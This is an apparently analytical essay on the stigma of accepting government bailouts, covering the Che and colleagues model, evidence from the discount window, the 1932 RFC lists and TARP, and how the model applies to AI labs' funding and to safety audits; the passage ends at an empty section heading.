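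By the theorem, when public money is cheap enough for a bailout to be worthwhile, a secret bailout and delayed stimulation are equally good, and no other arrangement of offers and disclosure in the first period does better. Short-lived stimulation is always worse. But an offer of 0.50 could lead to either delayed or short-lived stimulation, and the government can't choose which. It could rule out short-lived stimulation by offering 0.61. By the same arithmetic, this would cut society's net gain from 1.56 to 1.26 for every 100 firms, a loss that may be worth accepting to avoid the worse outcome.

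Secrecy would avoid that problem, but is hard to maintain. Che and colleagues describe how traders can work out which banks have used the discount window. The Federal Reserve's weekly report shows that total borrowing has risen, and traders can see which banks have stopped borrowing from other banks. In the 2018 version of the model, hiding recipients' names isn't enough to remove the stigma, even if no name leaks. Buyers can see which firms sold privately, and the sounder recipients stay out of period 2, so buyers can infer that the remaining sellers are weak recipients. The government would also have to stop private sales in period 1.

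Policymakers have still defended secrecy. The American Economic Association quotes Bernanke as saying in 2009 that releasing borrowers' names in real time "would have undermined the effectiveness of the emergency lending". Che and colleagues summarise research by Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez, who argue that investors examine collateral more closely in a crisis, that this creates adverse selection, and that concealing who has borrowed can reduce it. In Monash Business School's article, Choe suggests writing secrecy into emergency legislation, with disclosure after about ten years and criminal liability for wrongdoing. US law now requires the Federal Reserve to name discount window borrowers after two years. But secrecy takes away sound firms' chance to prove themselves by refusing a bailout.

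Theorem 5 also implies that one public programme is better than several. Suppose the government offered prices of 0.65 and 0.55 at the same time, and some weak firms took each. Firms that sell twice must all end up with the same total, so those that took 0.65 would get 0.10 less in period 2 than those that took 0.55. The period 2 price for firms that took 0.65 would fall below the average for weak firms. Those with somewhat better assets would then stay out of period 2, and total investment would fall.

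By this reasoning, the Federal Reserve should not have run its auctions alongside the discount window, since both lent to the same banks. Hu and Zhang (2023) argue in *Borrowing Stigma and Lending-of-Last-Resort Policies*, a later draft of their paper on the two programmes, that introducing the auctions encouraged banks to borrow. Both claims could be true, because adding a second programme may be better than leaving a stigmatised one alone but worse than running a single well-designed one. Che and colleagues also limit their result to programmes aimed at the same group of firms. Separate programmes for banks and carmakers, for example, don't sort the firms within either industry.

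### Where the argument is weakest

In the model, a firm that misses its first project suffers no lasting harm, and an equally good project comes along in period 2. Real firms may lose staff or customers in the meantime, or run out of cash. When investors can't see private sales, even a small loss from waiting can make accepting the bailout the better choice for a sound firm, because without that loss it would do equally well by accepting or refusing. In the first example, suppose a firm with an asset worth 0.7 expects its later project to bring a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.25. Waiting would then leave it 0.15 better off than never selling, while taking the bailout would leave it 0.20 better off.

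In the model, firms differ only in the quality of their assets, but real firms also differ in how much cash they have. A firm with poor assets and plenty of cash can wait, while one with excellent assets and an urgent bill can't. If firms refuse because they have cash, refusal signals cash rather than good assets. That may reassure a lender who worries about being repaid next month, but it is less useful to someone buying a long-term stake.

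A sound firm that doesn't need the money loses nothing by refusing it, but investors can still learn from the refusal if weak firms badly need the money. The signal fails when weak firms also lose nothing by refusing, which could happen if they can get money elsewhere on the same terms or don't qualify for the programme. Investors also have little reason to be impressed when a firm says it would refuse an offer nobody has made, since any firm can say that.

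Moral hazard, which the model leaves out, is a more serious problem, because the generous offers that make refusal convincing also weaken a firm's incentive to lend carefully. Suppose a firm could improve its assets from 0.2 to 0.7 by lending more carefully. Without a bailout, this would raise its final total from 1.00 to 1.40. If it expected the government to offer 0.65, it would have 1.40 with the poor assets and 1.60 with the good ones, so the offer would halve the reward for careful lending from 0.40 to 0.20. Even with an offer of 0.4, where weak firms get 1.15 under delayed stimulation, the reward is only 0.25.

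A government could protect that reward by promising in advance never to rescue anyone. But once a crisis begins, firms have already made their loans, and the government has a strong incentive to break its promise. Firms that foresee this have little reason to believe the promise.

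## What happened to banks that took public support, and to firms that refused it?

Economists can't see stigma directly in real markets, so they look for its effects. If banks fear stigma, they should borrow elsewhere even when public money is cheaper. If the fear is justified, depositors should withdraw their money when they learn that a bank has borrowed public money. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in American banks. They have much less evidence on whether refusing public support improves a firm's funding.

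### What banks paid to avoid the discount window

The Federal Reserve's rules once made borrowing at the discount window look bad. Until 2003 the window lent at less than the Fed's target rate. To stop banks overusing it, the Fed made each borrower show that it had exhausted its private sources of money, so anyone who heard that a bank had borrowed could conclude that it had few other options. In 2003 the Fed began charging sound banks more than the target rate and stopped requiring this proof, but borrowing stayed rare. Cutting the discount rate in August 2007 did little to change that, even though the Fed said that borrowing would count as a sign of strength.

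Banks may have avoided the Fed's discount window simply because they could borrow more cheaply elsewhere, so a lack of borrowers doesn't prove that stigma exists. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) uses a better test, comparing the window with the Term Auction Facility, through which the Fed auctioned loans during the crisis. Both lent to the same banks against the same collateral, but the window paid out sooner and let banks repay early.

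In the auctions, every winner paid the lowest rate the Fed had accepted. When the discount window charges 3%, a bank that bids 2.9% will pay 2.9% or less if it wins, and can borrow from the window at 3% if it loses. A bank that bids 3.5% might pay 3.4%, and it has no reason to take that risk unless it wants to avoid the window.

Many banks risked paying more at auction than at the discount window. The study covers 185 banks in 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008, and 56% of their bids were above the window's rate. Of these banks, 38 bid above that rate in every auction they entered, so occasional mistakes can't explain the pattern. From mid-March 2008 most auctions also settled above the window's rate, so banks that bid above it couldn't count on paying less than it.

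Among banks that bid above the window's rate, bids exceeded it by 0.44 percentage points on average, and by 1.43 points in the auction after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. On a 28-day loan of $100 million, those premiums come to about $34,000 and $111,000. These are minimum estimates of the banks' reluctance to use the window, since some might have paid even more to avoid it.

The banks probably feared being identified as borrowers. The Fed published weekly borrowing totals for each of its regional districts, and outsiders could identify a borrower more easily in a small district than in New York. Banks outside New York were more likely to bid above the discount window's rate.

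But banks took the stigmatised money when the saving was large enough. Of the 185 banks, 118 also borrowed from the window at least once during the period, typically overnight. Borrowing the same amount through a 28-day auction loan would have cost them $2.21 in interest for every $1 they paid at the window.

All these figures measure what banks feared, and banks could have been wrong about how investors would react. Armantier and colleagues mention one case that supports the fear. Northern Rock received emergency funds from the Bank of England, and an official British report concluded that a leak of this news to the BBC was instrumental in the bank's collapse. But Northern Rock was already in trouble, so it is hard to isolate the leak's effect.

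### What happened when a newspaper named the borrowers

A partial disclosure of bank loans in 1932 comes closer to an experiment. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a US government agency, began lending to struggling banks that February and at first kept their names secret. In July, Congress required it to report them, and on August 22 the *New York Times* published the first of several partial lists. The lists left out many borrowers, so researchers can compare banks whose loans were made public with banks whose loans were not.

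*Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) quotes an early draft of Anbil's research, which estimated that the stigma reduced banks' ratio of deposits to assets by 5–7%. A 2017 working-paper version of Anbil's article also reported that the stigma faded for banks on the early lists once later lists named others. This finding is not in the abstract of the published article, so it deserves less weight. It is plausible, though, because depositors learn less about any one bank from a list that names a large share of all banks.

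Publication also put off banks that had never borrowed. Vossmeyer collected the RFC's records for all 1,794 banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. The RFC received an average of 3.45 applications a day from new applicants in those states before publication and 0.60 a day afterwards, and the number stayed low for more than a year. Stigma may not account for the whole fall, because many of the banks that needed help had already applied by August, and in March 1933 the government temporarily closed every bank in the country, which disrupted all kinds of lending.

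The banks named in the newspaper suffered less than this drop might suggest. Vossmeyer estimates that every $10,000 lent by the RFC led the bank that received it to lend about $5,740. Publication reduced that lending by an estimated $319 and raised a bank's chance of failing by only about half a percentage point. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether publication did harm. By Vossmeyer's account, Butkiewicz (1995) found that it cancelled out the RFC's early success, while Mason (2001) found that it had positive effects.

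The lists also changed which banks borrowed from the RFC. In *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer studied national banks in the Atlanta Fed's district. These banks could borrow from the RFC or from the discount window, which still kept its borrowers' names secret. After the first list appeared, 44 of them borrowed from the RFC and 88 borrowed only from the discount window.

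The two groups' balance sheets had looked fairly similar in December 1931. Two years later, the banks that had gone to the RFC held fewer Treasury securities, which are easy to sell in an emergency. The gap was 12 percentage points of deposits. Anbil and Vossmeyer conclude that stronger banks had moved away from the RFC while weaker ones kept using it, much as the theory of separating predicts. But using the RFC may partly have caused the weakness they found. They also suggest that some banks may have let their reserves run down because they expected the RFC to keep lending to them.

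*Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) compares changes in the loans and investments of several groups of banks in the same district. The table gives each group's change, in percentage points, relative to banks that borrowed only from the window.

| Banks | Loans | Bonds and other securities |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the newspaper | −15.3 | −9.8 |
| Went to the RFC after the first list | −5.5 | −5.2 |
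| Switched from the RFC to the window | About the same | −4.1 |

The named banks did worst, even among banks that used the RFC, and were 52% more likely to borrow from it again. Once the public knew they had borrowed, they had less reputation left to protect, and they may have needed the money to replace lost deposits.

After the bank closure of March 1933, the US government reopened banks in stages, which gave the public a rough indication of which ones were healthy. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade. These banks had not chosen to accept or refuse anything, so the study is evidence about how depositors react to a government's apparent opinion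 of a bank.

### Why stigma is hard to remove

*Overcoming Discount Window Stigma* (Armantier and Holt, 2020) reports a laboratory game in which players decided whether to borrow from a facility like the discount window. Regular borrowing at random overcame the stigma, but making the loans cheaper or the borrowing harder to detect did not.

This follows because a choice reveals a bank's condition only if sound and troubled banks make it at different rates. Suppose 10 banks in every 100 are in trouble and only those 10 borrow. Anyone who sees a bank borrow then knows it is in trouble. If a lottery makes 20 sound banks borrow as well, only a third of borrowers are in trouble, and any borrower might have been picked by the lottery.

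Armantier and Holt (2023), in *Discount Window Stigma with Random Borrowing*, found that random borrowing still worked after shocks to the players' solvency or cash supply. But in further experiments, stigma was difficult to remove once a facility had acquired it. Reuters' *NY Fed report warns discount window stigma may never go away* (2024) quotes their view that even free loans "may not be sufficient to fully cure stigma". Laboratory players don't have depositors who might panic or careers that might end, so the experiments are better evidence about which remedies could work than about how strong stigma is at a real bank.

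The largest US banks tried something similar to random borrowing in March 2020. As the pandemic unsettled markets, eight of them borrowed from the discount window together and announced it. JPMorgan's chief financial officer had said the month before that using the window would help "break the stigma". The Fed had also just cut the window's rate to 0.25%, its lowest ever.

Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, examined whether this worked, using records of individual overnight loans between banks in the federal funds market from April 2014 to July 2024. They counted a loan as evidence of stigma if the borrower paid more than the window's rate. On March 20, 2020, three days after the announcement, US banks paid more than that rate for 83% of the federal funds they borrowed. The average premium that month was only about 0.04 percentage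 points, and the evidence of stigma faded over the rest of the year.

The stigma of borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window returned in July 2022, eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, and was still present in mid-2024. In the year after the bank failures of spring 2023, smaller US banks paid more than the window's rate for about half of the federal funds they borrowed.

The legal scholar Hal Scott disputes this reading. Federal funds loans are unsecured, while the discount window requires collateral, so banks may pay a higher rate for them to keep their collateral free. Armantier and colleagues reply that about two-thirds of the collateral at the window consists of assets that private lenders usually won't accept, such as consumer loans, so a bank gives up little by pledging it. During the 2023 turmoil, banks that paid the higher rate could on average have borrowed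 76% of the money from the window with collateral they had already pledged. This weakens Scott's objection but doesn't refute it. The objection doesn't apply to the 2007–2008 auctions, which required the same collateral as the window.

The extra interest banks have paid in recent years is also very small. Armantier and colleagues estimate that smaller banks paid nearly $500 million extra in the year after the 2023 failures, but that estimate seems to count a full year's premium for every night of borrowing. They report that these banks borrowed about $1.3 billion a day at an average of 0.13 percentage points above the window's rate. Because that is an annual rate, the extra cost over a year would be about $1.7 million. A bank borrowing $100 million overnight would have paid about $360 extra. A slight worry about its reputation, or even the nuisance of dealing with the Fed, could be enough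 to keep a bank away at that price, so these premiums are much weaker evidence of fear than those of 2008.

### The nine banks that had to accept together

In October 2008, the US government tried to prevent stigma by making the largest banks take public money. Congress had created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to buy bad assets, but the Treasury decided to put money into banks in return for preferred shares and warrants (rights to buy ordinary shares later). On October 13, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of the nine largest banks. According to a *New Yorker* account cited by Che and colleagues, he "compelled" them to be the first participants in order to eliminate the stigma.

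Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, later recalled warning the bankers that TARP would become stigmatised if they didn't all take the money. He hoped that if they did, smaller banks would "feel free to apply for TARP funding without stigma" (Geithner's memoir, quoted in Vossmeyer).

When all nine banks have to accept, investors learn nothing about any one of them from its acceptance. But a small bank that applies later has chosen to, and investors may still wonder why. Because they know the large banks were under pressure to accept, the large banks' participation only partly reassures them about the small one. Using auction evidence from 2007 and 2008, Armantier and colleagues found no sign that a bank became less reluctant to use the discount window after more of its peers had used it, which gives some reason to doubt that other banks' participation helps much.

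The terms were generous. Che and colleagues cite an estimate by Veronesi and Zingales (2010) that the government paid the nine banks $125 billion for securities worth between $86 billion and $109 billion, overpaying by at least $16 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2012 that the government would make money overall on its investments in financial institutions other than the insurer AIG. A profit wouldn't show that the original price was fair, because the government had taken the risk that the banks would fail. In the bailout model, a sound firm can best prove itself by refusing a generous offer, but Paulson's approach removed that chance for the nine banks.

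Banks that took public support could still choose when to repay it. In April 2009, *Bloomberg* reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was eager to repay the money, which he called a "scarlet letter", meaning a badge of shame. If sound banks can repay sooner than weak ones, repaying early can signal strength in much the same way as refusing support.

But banks had other reasons to want to leave TARP, including its limits on executive pay. Che and colleagues cite Wilson and Wu (2012), who found that early exit was related to chief executives' pay as well as to a bank's size, capital and financial condition. Che and colleagues also cite two studies from 2012, by Bayazitova and Shivdasani and by Cadman, Carter and Lynch, which found that the pay limits made banks reluctant to accept the money.

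A chief executive who dislikes a pay limit may blame stigma because it sounds more respectable. Secrecy should ease a bank's fear of stigma, which depends on outsiders finding out who took the money, but not its dislike of a pay limit, which applies whether or not anyone knows. Banks' reluctance to join TARP, or their hurry to leave, doesn't by itself show which motive they had. The auction bids are more informative, because neither the auctions nor the discount window came with pay limits.

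### Did refusing help anyone?

When strong firms refuse public money and later borrow at low rates, the refusal may not have lowered those rates. Suppose lenders already know which firms are sound, and charge sound firms 5% interest and weak ones 8%. If the sound firms turn down a bailout and the weak ones take it, the firms that refused will pay three percentage points less than those that accepted, but they would have paid 5% anyway. Economists call this a selection problem, because the firms themselves chose which group to be in.

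The best-known case is Ford, which declined rescue loans under TARP's programme for carmakers in late 2008, while its Detroit rivals General Motors and Chrysler took them. *The New York Times*, which Che and colleagues quote, wrote at the time that refusing could let Ford portray itself as "the healthiest of Detroit's automakers". This suggests that observers connected refusal with strength. But a carmaker that could get by without a rescue was probably in better shape than rivals that couldn't, and lenders could also see that from other evidence, such as its accounts. Even if Ford later borrowed more cheaply than its rivals or its shares did better, that wouldn't show how much of the advantage came from refusing. Customers may also have preferred buying from a company that hadn't needed rescuing, which would have helped Ford even if investors had learned nothing from the refusal.

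The evidence on securities dealers has the same problem. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) studied borrowing from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which the Fed set up in 2008 to lend to dealers. Che and colleagues report that, in this study, dealers with a larger share of collateral backed by government agencies borrowed less from the facility despite its attractive terms, which they take as evidence of stigma. But these dealers could also borrow more easily elsewhere, so they needed the Fed less. The finding is consistent with stronger firms refusing support, but it doesn't show whether refusing got them better terms.

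Some banks that avoided public money were weak. In their study of 2014 to 2024, Armantier and colleagues found that 0.7% of all banks failed, compared with 0.4% of those that had borrowed from the discount window and 2.4% of those that had paid more than the window's rate to borrow elsewhere. Of 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, nine had paid above the window's rate in the previous 90 days and only one had used the window.

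The failure rates rest on small numbers, since only 49 banks failed in ten years. Some banks that borrowed from the discount window also failed, including First Republic, which had $63.5 billion in loans from it a few weeks before failing. The comparison also doesn't show that avoiding the window made banks fail. Lenders charge weak banks more, so a weak bank that wants to avoid the window often has to pay more than the window's rate. A sound bank that is just as reluctant to use the window can usually borrow elsewhere for less than that rate, so it isn't counted as avoiding the window.

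Still, an investor who assumed that banks avoiding the window were strong would have made some bad mistakes. In the bailout model, too, some weak firms sell privately and look like holdouts. A firm that refuses public support but pays a high price for private money may also be weak. Refusing is better evidence of strength when the firm can also show that it borrows cheaply or doesn't need to borrow, but then investors might have trusted it without the refusal.

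Banks that stayed away from the RFC in the 1930s don't seem to have gained by it either. Vossmeyer identified 218 banks that never applied but resembled those the RFC approved, reasoning that fear of stigma might have kept them away. Thirty-seven of them failed. Vossmeyer estimates from simulations that RFC loans would have lowered their chance of failure by 1.6 percentage points, and that each $10,000 lent to them would have led to $6,640 of extra lending. Some of the 218 may have had other reasons for not applying, and a bank that never applied had no public refusal to show depositors. The study is therefore better evidence about the harm of going without help than about the value of refusal as a signal.

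In 1932, some banks left the RFC for another public lender, the Federal Reserve's discount window. They kept up their lending, which makes them look more like a success for refusal, but they still relied on public support. The window charged less than the RFC and kept borrowers' names secret, but it required better collateral, so a bank needed good assets to switch.

The 1932 lists of borrowers let economists fairly test what happens to banks that accept public money, because the public learned about some borrowers and not others. No comparable event has revealed which firms refused it. To test refusal the same way, researchers would need a group of similar firms that had all refused the same offer, and investors would need to have learned about only some of the refusals, for reasons unrelated to the firms' strength.

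## Do the conditions of the bailout model hold for frontier AI labs?

The bailout results apply to AI labs only to the extent that the model's conditions hold for them. Those conditions are that investors can't see a firm's quality, which keeps sound firms from raising money; that the government offers better terms than private investors do; that firms choose freely and visibly whether to accept; and that they need investors later.

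At the end of 2026 the bailout model fitted leading labs poorly, mainly because they could still raise enormous sums privately. It fitted labs inside large listed companies even worse. The closest match is a smaller private lab, or perhaps a national lab, which a government backs because it wants AI developed domestically. These judgements come from comparing a theoretical model with public information about a few companies, mostly Anthropic.

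### What investors still can't see

Outsiders knew Anthropic's finances mainly from press reports until it published its share prospectus, the S-1, on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) found from the prospectus that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Tully's lower figure of $122 billion counted only cash and short-term investments.

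Public accounts can keep investors from mistaking a large reported loss for a need for help. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

Anthropic added its third-quarter results on November 2. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, while operating results went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

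Publishing accounts doesn't certify them. Nobody had audited the third-quarter figures, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has vouched for the prospectus's accuracy. But shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives investors some reason to trust it.

Williams thinks the biggest open question is why revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Demand for Anthropic's products might be close to its limit, or the slowdown might be temporary. The answer would count as hidden quality only if Anthropic knew it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said demand is hard to forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Uncertainty that a company shares with its investors may lower its share price, but it doesn't cause adverse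 selection, because the company has no private knowledge to act on.

A lab does know more than investors about its unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed a little of what it knows in November, when it wrote that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Outsiders can't check the internal estimates behind that statement.

Some investors are better informed than others, whereas the model assumes that all buyers are equally uninformed. When Anthropic listed, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought $26.0 billion of its shares at the same price as the public. Those that supply Anthropic's compute can see how much it uses. Their willingness to invest might reassure other investors, but they also have an interest in keeping a customer funded. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone.

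Smaller private labs can hide more, since they don't have to publish accounts like these. Outsiders may learn little even from their valuations. 鲍's article *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元*, on a Chinese financial site, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who points out that venture capital funds have a lot of freedom in valuing their holdings. A fund can keep a struggling company on its books at an old, higher value.

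A lab inside a listed company gets its money from the parent, whose managers can inspect its models and its spending. The parent's shareholders know less, but they own a share of the whole company, so news about the lab affects them less. If the lab makes up a tenth of the parent's value and bad news lowers the lab's value by 10%, the parent loses only 1% of its value.

In the bailout model, investors also cannot see the value of the assets a firm already owns, but they know that every firm's project brings the same gain. With an AI lab, investors are mostly unsure about the project, which is to build better and more profitable AI models. This makes refusing help a less reliable signal, because the labs with the best projects may lose the most by waiting.

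In the earlier example, a firm with an asset worth 0.7 ended up with 1.60 by refusing an offer of 0.65 and 1.40 by accepting it. If its own projects brought a gain of 0.50 instead of 0.25 and prices stayed the same, it would end up with 1.85 by refusing and 1.90 by accepting, so it would accept the offer.

### Is there a funding freeze?

Anthropic had no trouble selling its shares. On November 17 it expected to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. The offering grew to 1.127 billion shares at $83, including the extra shares that its banks had the option to buy. Anthropic announced that the offering and the separate sale to technology companies raised $119.5 billion before costs. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

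That first-day rise means Anthropic could have charged more. The difference comes to more than $15 billion on the 1.1 billion shares that the company itself sold to the public. Investors' doubts about hidden quality may explain part of this discount, but a company that can sell shares at slightly too low a price can still raise money.

*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI, whose accounts are still confidential, raised less than half of the $30 billion it wanted. Investors may have preferred other companies or thought OpenAI's price too high. The shortfall is therefore not clear evidence of the start of a freeze, in which adverse selection drives out the soundest firms.

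International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) describes a new group of AI companies attracting investment in the third quarter alongside better-known ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic received about 40% of the $510 billion that venture investors worldwide put into companies in the first half of 2026, according to *2026，AI 重写风投*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

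None of these figures separates out smaller or national labs that train their own advanced models, so some of those labs could be facing a freeze. The strongest hint comes from outside AI, where 鲍 reports that many highly valued private companies would rather stay private than list at a lower price. Sound firms in the model do the same when buyers undervalue them, but the owners of an overvalued company might also do this to avoid admitting that it is overvalued.

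A lab inside a listed company relies on its parent to raise money, so a funding freeze would affect the lab only through the parent. In June 2026 SpaceX, which has an AI business, raised $75 billion by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Hidden quality doesn't always cause a freeze. In Che and colleagues' model, every firm can raise money if the gain from a project is at least the gap between the highest and average asset values. When asset values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap is 0.5. If projects bring a gain of 0.5, buyers pay the average value of 0.5, and even the owner of an asset worth 1 is just willing to sell. Similarly, investors who expect huge gains from AI may fund labs they can't tell apart.

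Without a freeze, the model also gives little reason to expect stigma. Any government offer above 0.5 would be good enough for every firm in this example. Che and colleagues note that when all firms accept a bailout, accepting reveals nothing, so the later market works as if there had been no bailout. A lab might still look weak for accepting help, but for a reason the model leaves out. For instance, strong labs might refuse because of the conditions attached, leaving mostly weak ones to accept.

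### Could a government beat the market's terms?

An attractive government offer for Anthropic's shares would have been expensive in November 2026. The government would have had to pay more than $83 a share before the listing and more than $97 by the end of the first day.

A government could more easily make an attractive offer of compute. Anthropic wrote that compute on short contracts cost it significantly more than compute on contracts lasting several years. If a government could supply chips immediately at the long-contract price, even a rich lab might accept. Accepting wouldn't necessarily suggest weakness, because a lab can run short of chips when its products sell better than it expected.

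The size of the subsidy matters too. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months after September 30 come to $70.7 billion, mostly for compute. A $1 billion grant would cover about five days of those commitments, but ten years of spending at a lab that spends $100 million a year. A parent company such as Google, which has even more cash than Anthropic had in June, has little need of a grant that size for its lab.

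Some forms of support appeal much more to weak labs than to strong ones. If a state offers each lab a set price for its shares, only labs that think their shares are worth less will accept, as with asset sales in the model.

Guarantees can have an even stronger effect. Suppose a government guarantees a $10 billion loan to a lab, and lenders would otherwise lose half their money if the lab defaulted. The guarantee covers an expected loss of $1 billion if the lab has a 20% chance of default, but only $100 million if it has a 2% chance. If both labs pay the same fee, the weaker one gets a much better deal.

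A compute grant doesn't require a lab to give up an asset. Free compute worth $1 billion saves that much for any lab, weak or strong, that would otherwise have bought it. Labs short of cash may want the grant more, but a strong lab has no reason to turn it down unless applying is a nuisance or the conditions are unwelcome.

An audit brings no money, so it can't offer a lab better funding terms than the market does. It also takes up staff time and may uncover something embarrassing. The general logic of signals still applies to audits, but the model's results about restoring funding don't.

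### What would accepting reveal?

Suppose 30 of 100 labs are weak, and investors can't tell which. If 90% of the weak labs and 30% of the strong ones accept support, then 27 weak labs and 21 strong ones accept. To investors, a lab that accepts therefore has a 56% chance of being weak (27 out of 48), while one that refuses has a 6% chance (3 out of 52).

The table compares this with two other ways of deciding who gets support.

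| How labs get support | Chance that a recipient is weak | Chance that a non-recipient is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Labs choose: 90% of weak and 30% of strong labs accept | 56% | 6% |
| Every lab must accept | 30% | No non-recipients |
| Government chooses on merit: 20% of weak and 60% of strong labs get it | 12.5% | 46% |

48 labs receive support whether labs decide for themselves to take it or the government selects them on merit. Investors therefore can't tell from the number of recipients whether to think better or worse of those labs unless they also know how the labs were selected.

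How much accepting or refusing support changes a lab's value depends on how uncertain investors were about the lab beforehand. Suppose a strong lab is worth $100 billion and a weak one $50 billion. Investors who see a 30% chance that a lab is weak will value it at $85 billion. If labs can choose whether to take support, accepting it lowers that value to about $72 billion and refusing it raises the value to about $97 billion, not counting what the support itself is worth.

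If the lab has published its accounts and investors see only a 2% chance that it is weak, they value it at $99 billion. If they still expect weak and strong labs to accept at the same rates as before, accepting raises the chance of weakness to about 6% and lowers the lab's value by about $2 billion, while refusing raises its value by only about $0.9 billion. Public accounts therefore reduce both the loss from accepting help and the gain from refusing it.

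Accounts reveal much less about a lab's safety, though, so investors could still learn something from its agreeing to an audit.

The next table gives likely answers for the main forms of government involvement, although the details depend on the law and each programme's terms.

| Form | Voluntary? | Visible to investors? | Who would want it most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Yes, unless a law or contract requires it | The agreement often is; the findings may not be | Safe labs that outsiders doubt |
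| Government evaluation | Often, but refusing may anger a regulator or customer | The agreement often is; the results may be secret | Labs confident in their models, or hoping to sell to government |
| Compute grant | Yes, labs usually apply | Usually, if the government names recipients | Labs short of chips or cash |
| Guarantee | Yes | Lenders must know; others may not | Labs most likely to default |
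| State shareholding | Usually, but a government can apply pressure | Yes in a listed lab; less certain in a private one | Labs that think investors overvalue them, or that want political protection |

If investors think a government pressured a lab into accepting audits or subsidies, as the US Treasury pressured nine large banks into accepting capital in 2008, they should interpret the lab's acceptance more as they would if every lab had to accept.

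A publicly listed lab has to tell its shareholders anything likely to matter to them, which would include a large government stake. A private lab can keep a deal quiet for longer, unless the government announces it. A very large parent company might never mention a grant to its lab, because the sum is too small to affect the company.

Investors in a national lab may have known about government support from the start, in which case another grant reveals little. Losing a grant could still be bad news if investors think the government knows something they don't.

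Labs also tend to announce their private fundraising. In the 2018 version of the model, where investors can see private sales, a firm that sells early looks weaker. Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered from this. Its valuation rose from $965 billion in its $65 billion round in May to $1.5 trillion at its listing six months later. But its revenue grew so quickly in between that any penalty would be hard to detect.

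### Will the lab need investors again?

Readers of Anthropic's first filing estimated its compute commitments at $630 billion to about $800 billion, partly because the company had left the total blank. On November 2 the company reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all related to compute, and on November 10 it raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

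The listing and the sale to technology companies brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before costs. Together with the $131 billion it already had, this makes about $249 billion, which is more than three times what it has committed to spend in the first 12 months but about $200 billion less than its commitments through 2030. The rest has to come from customers or investors.

Anthropic's customers haven't promised nearly that much. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. Many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if it doesn't use it. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

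Che and colleagues note that stigma still matters if a firm's earnings from earlier projects don't fully cover its later needs. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing quickly, the company may not need investors again, so it could accept public help without worrying much about what they think. If growth stalls, it will need investors when they have the most reason to suspect weakness. Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it considers possible, which should make it less likely to need investors after a slowdown.

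A lab with a lot of cash can also wait for stigma to fade. Che and colleagues note that the TARP money held by banks fell from a peak of $235.3 billion in February 2009 to $80.4 billion in January 2010, and take this as a sign that recipients had little trouble raising private money after the crisis. But for banks that reopened late in 1933, stigma lasted a decade.

A smaller private lab may need new investors within months, so it has more to fear from stigma than a lab with Anthropic's reserves, and it is less able to wait for refusal to restore its funding. A lab inside a listed company may never need outside investors if its parent keeps funding it. The same could be true of a national lab funded mainly by the government. Stigma among private investors would then matter less to it, but it would have more reason to worry that the next government will stop the funding.

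## Does agreeing to a safety audit signal weakness?

An audit brings a lab no money, so a lab that is short of money has no reason to agree to one on that account. The lab gets a report, which is worth most to a lab that expects to do well. Suppose investors would add $5 billion to a lab's value if it passed and subtract $5 billion if it failed. A safe lab with a 95% chance of passing would gain $4.5 billion on average by agreeing, while an unsafe lab with a 30% chance would lose $2 billion.

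The safest labs should be the most eager to accept an audit, whereas in the bailout model the weakest firms are the most eager to accept a bailout. Agreeing to an audit should therefore be good news about a lab, as long as the audit can separate safe labs from unsafe ones and investors care about the difference.

### Why silence can be bad news

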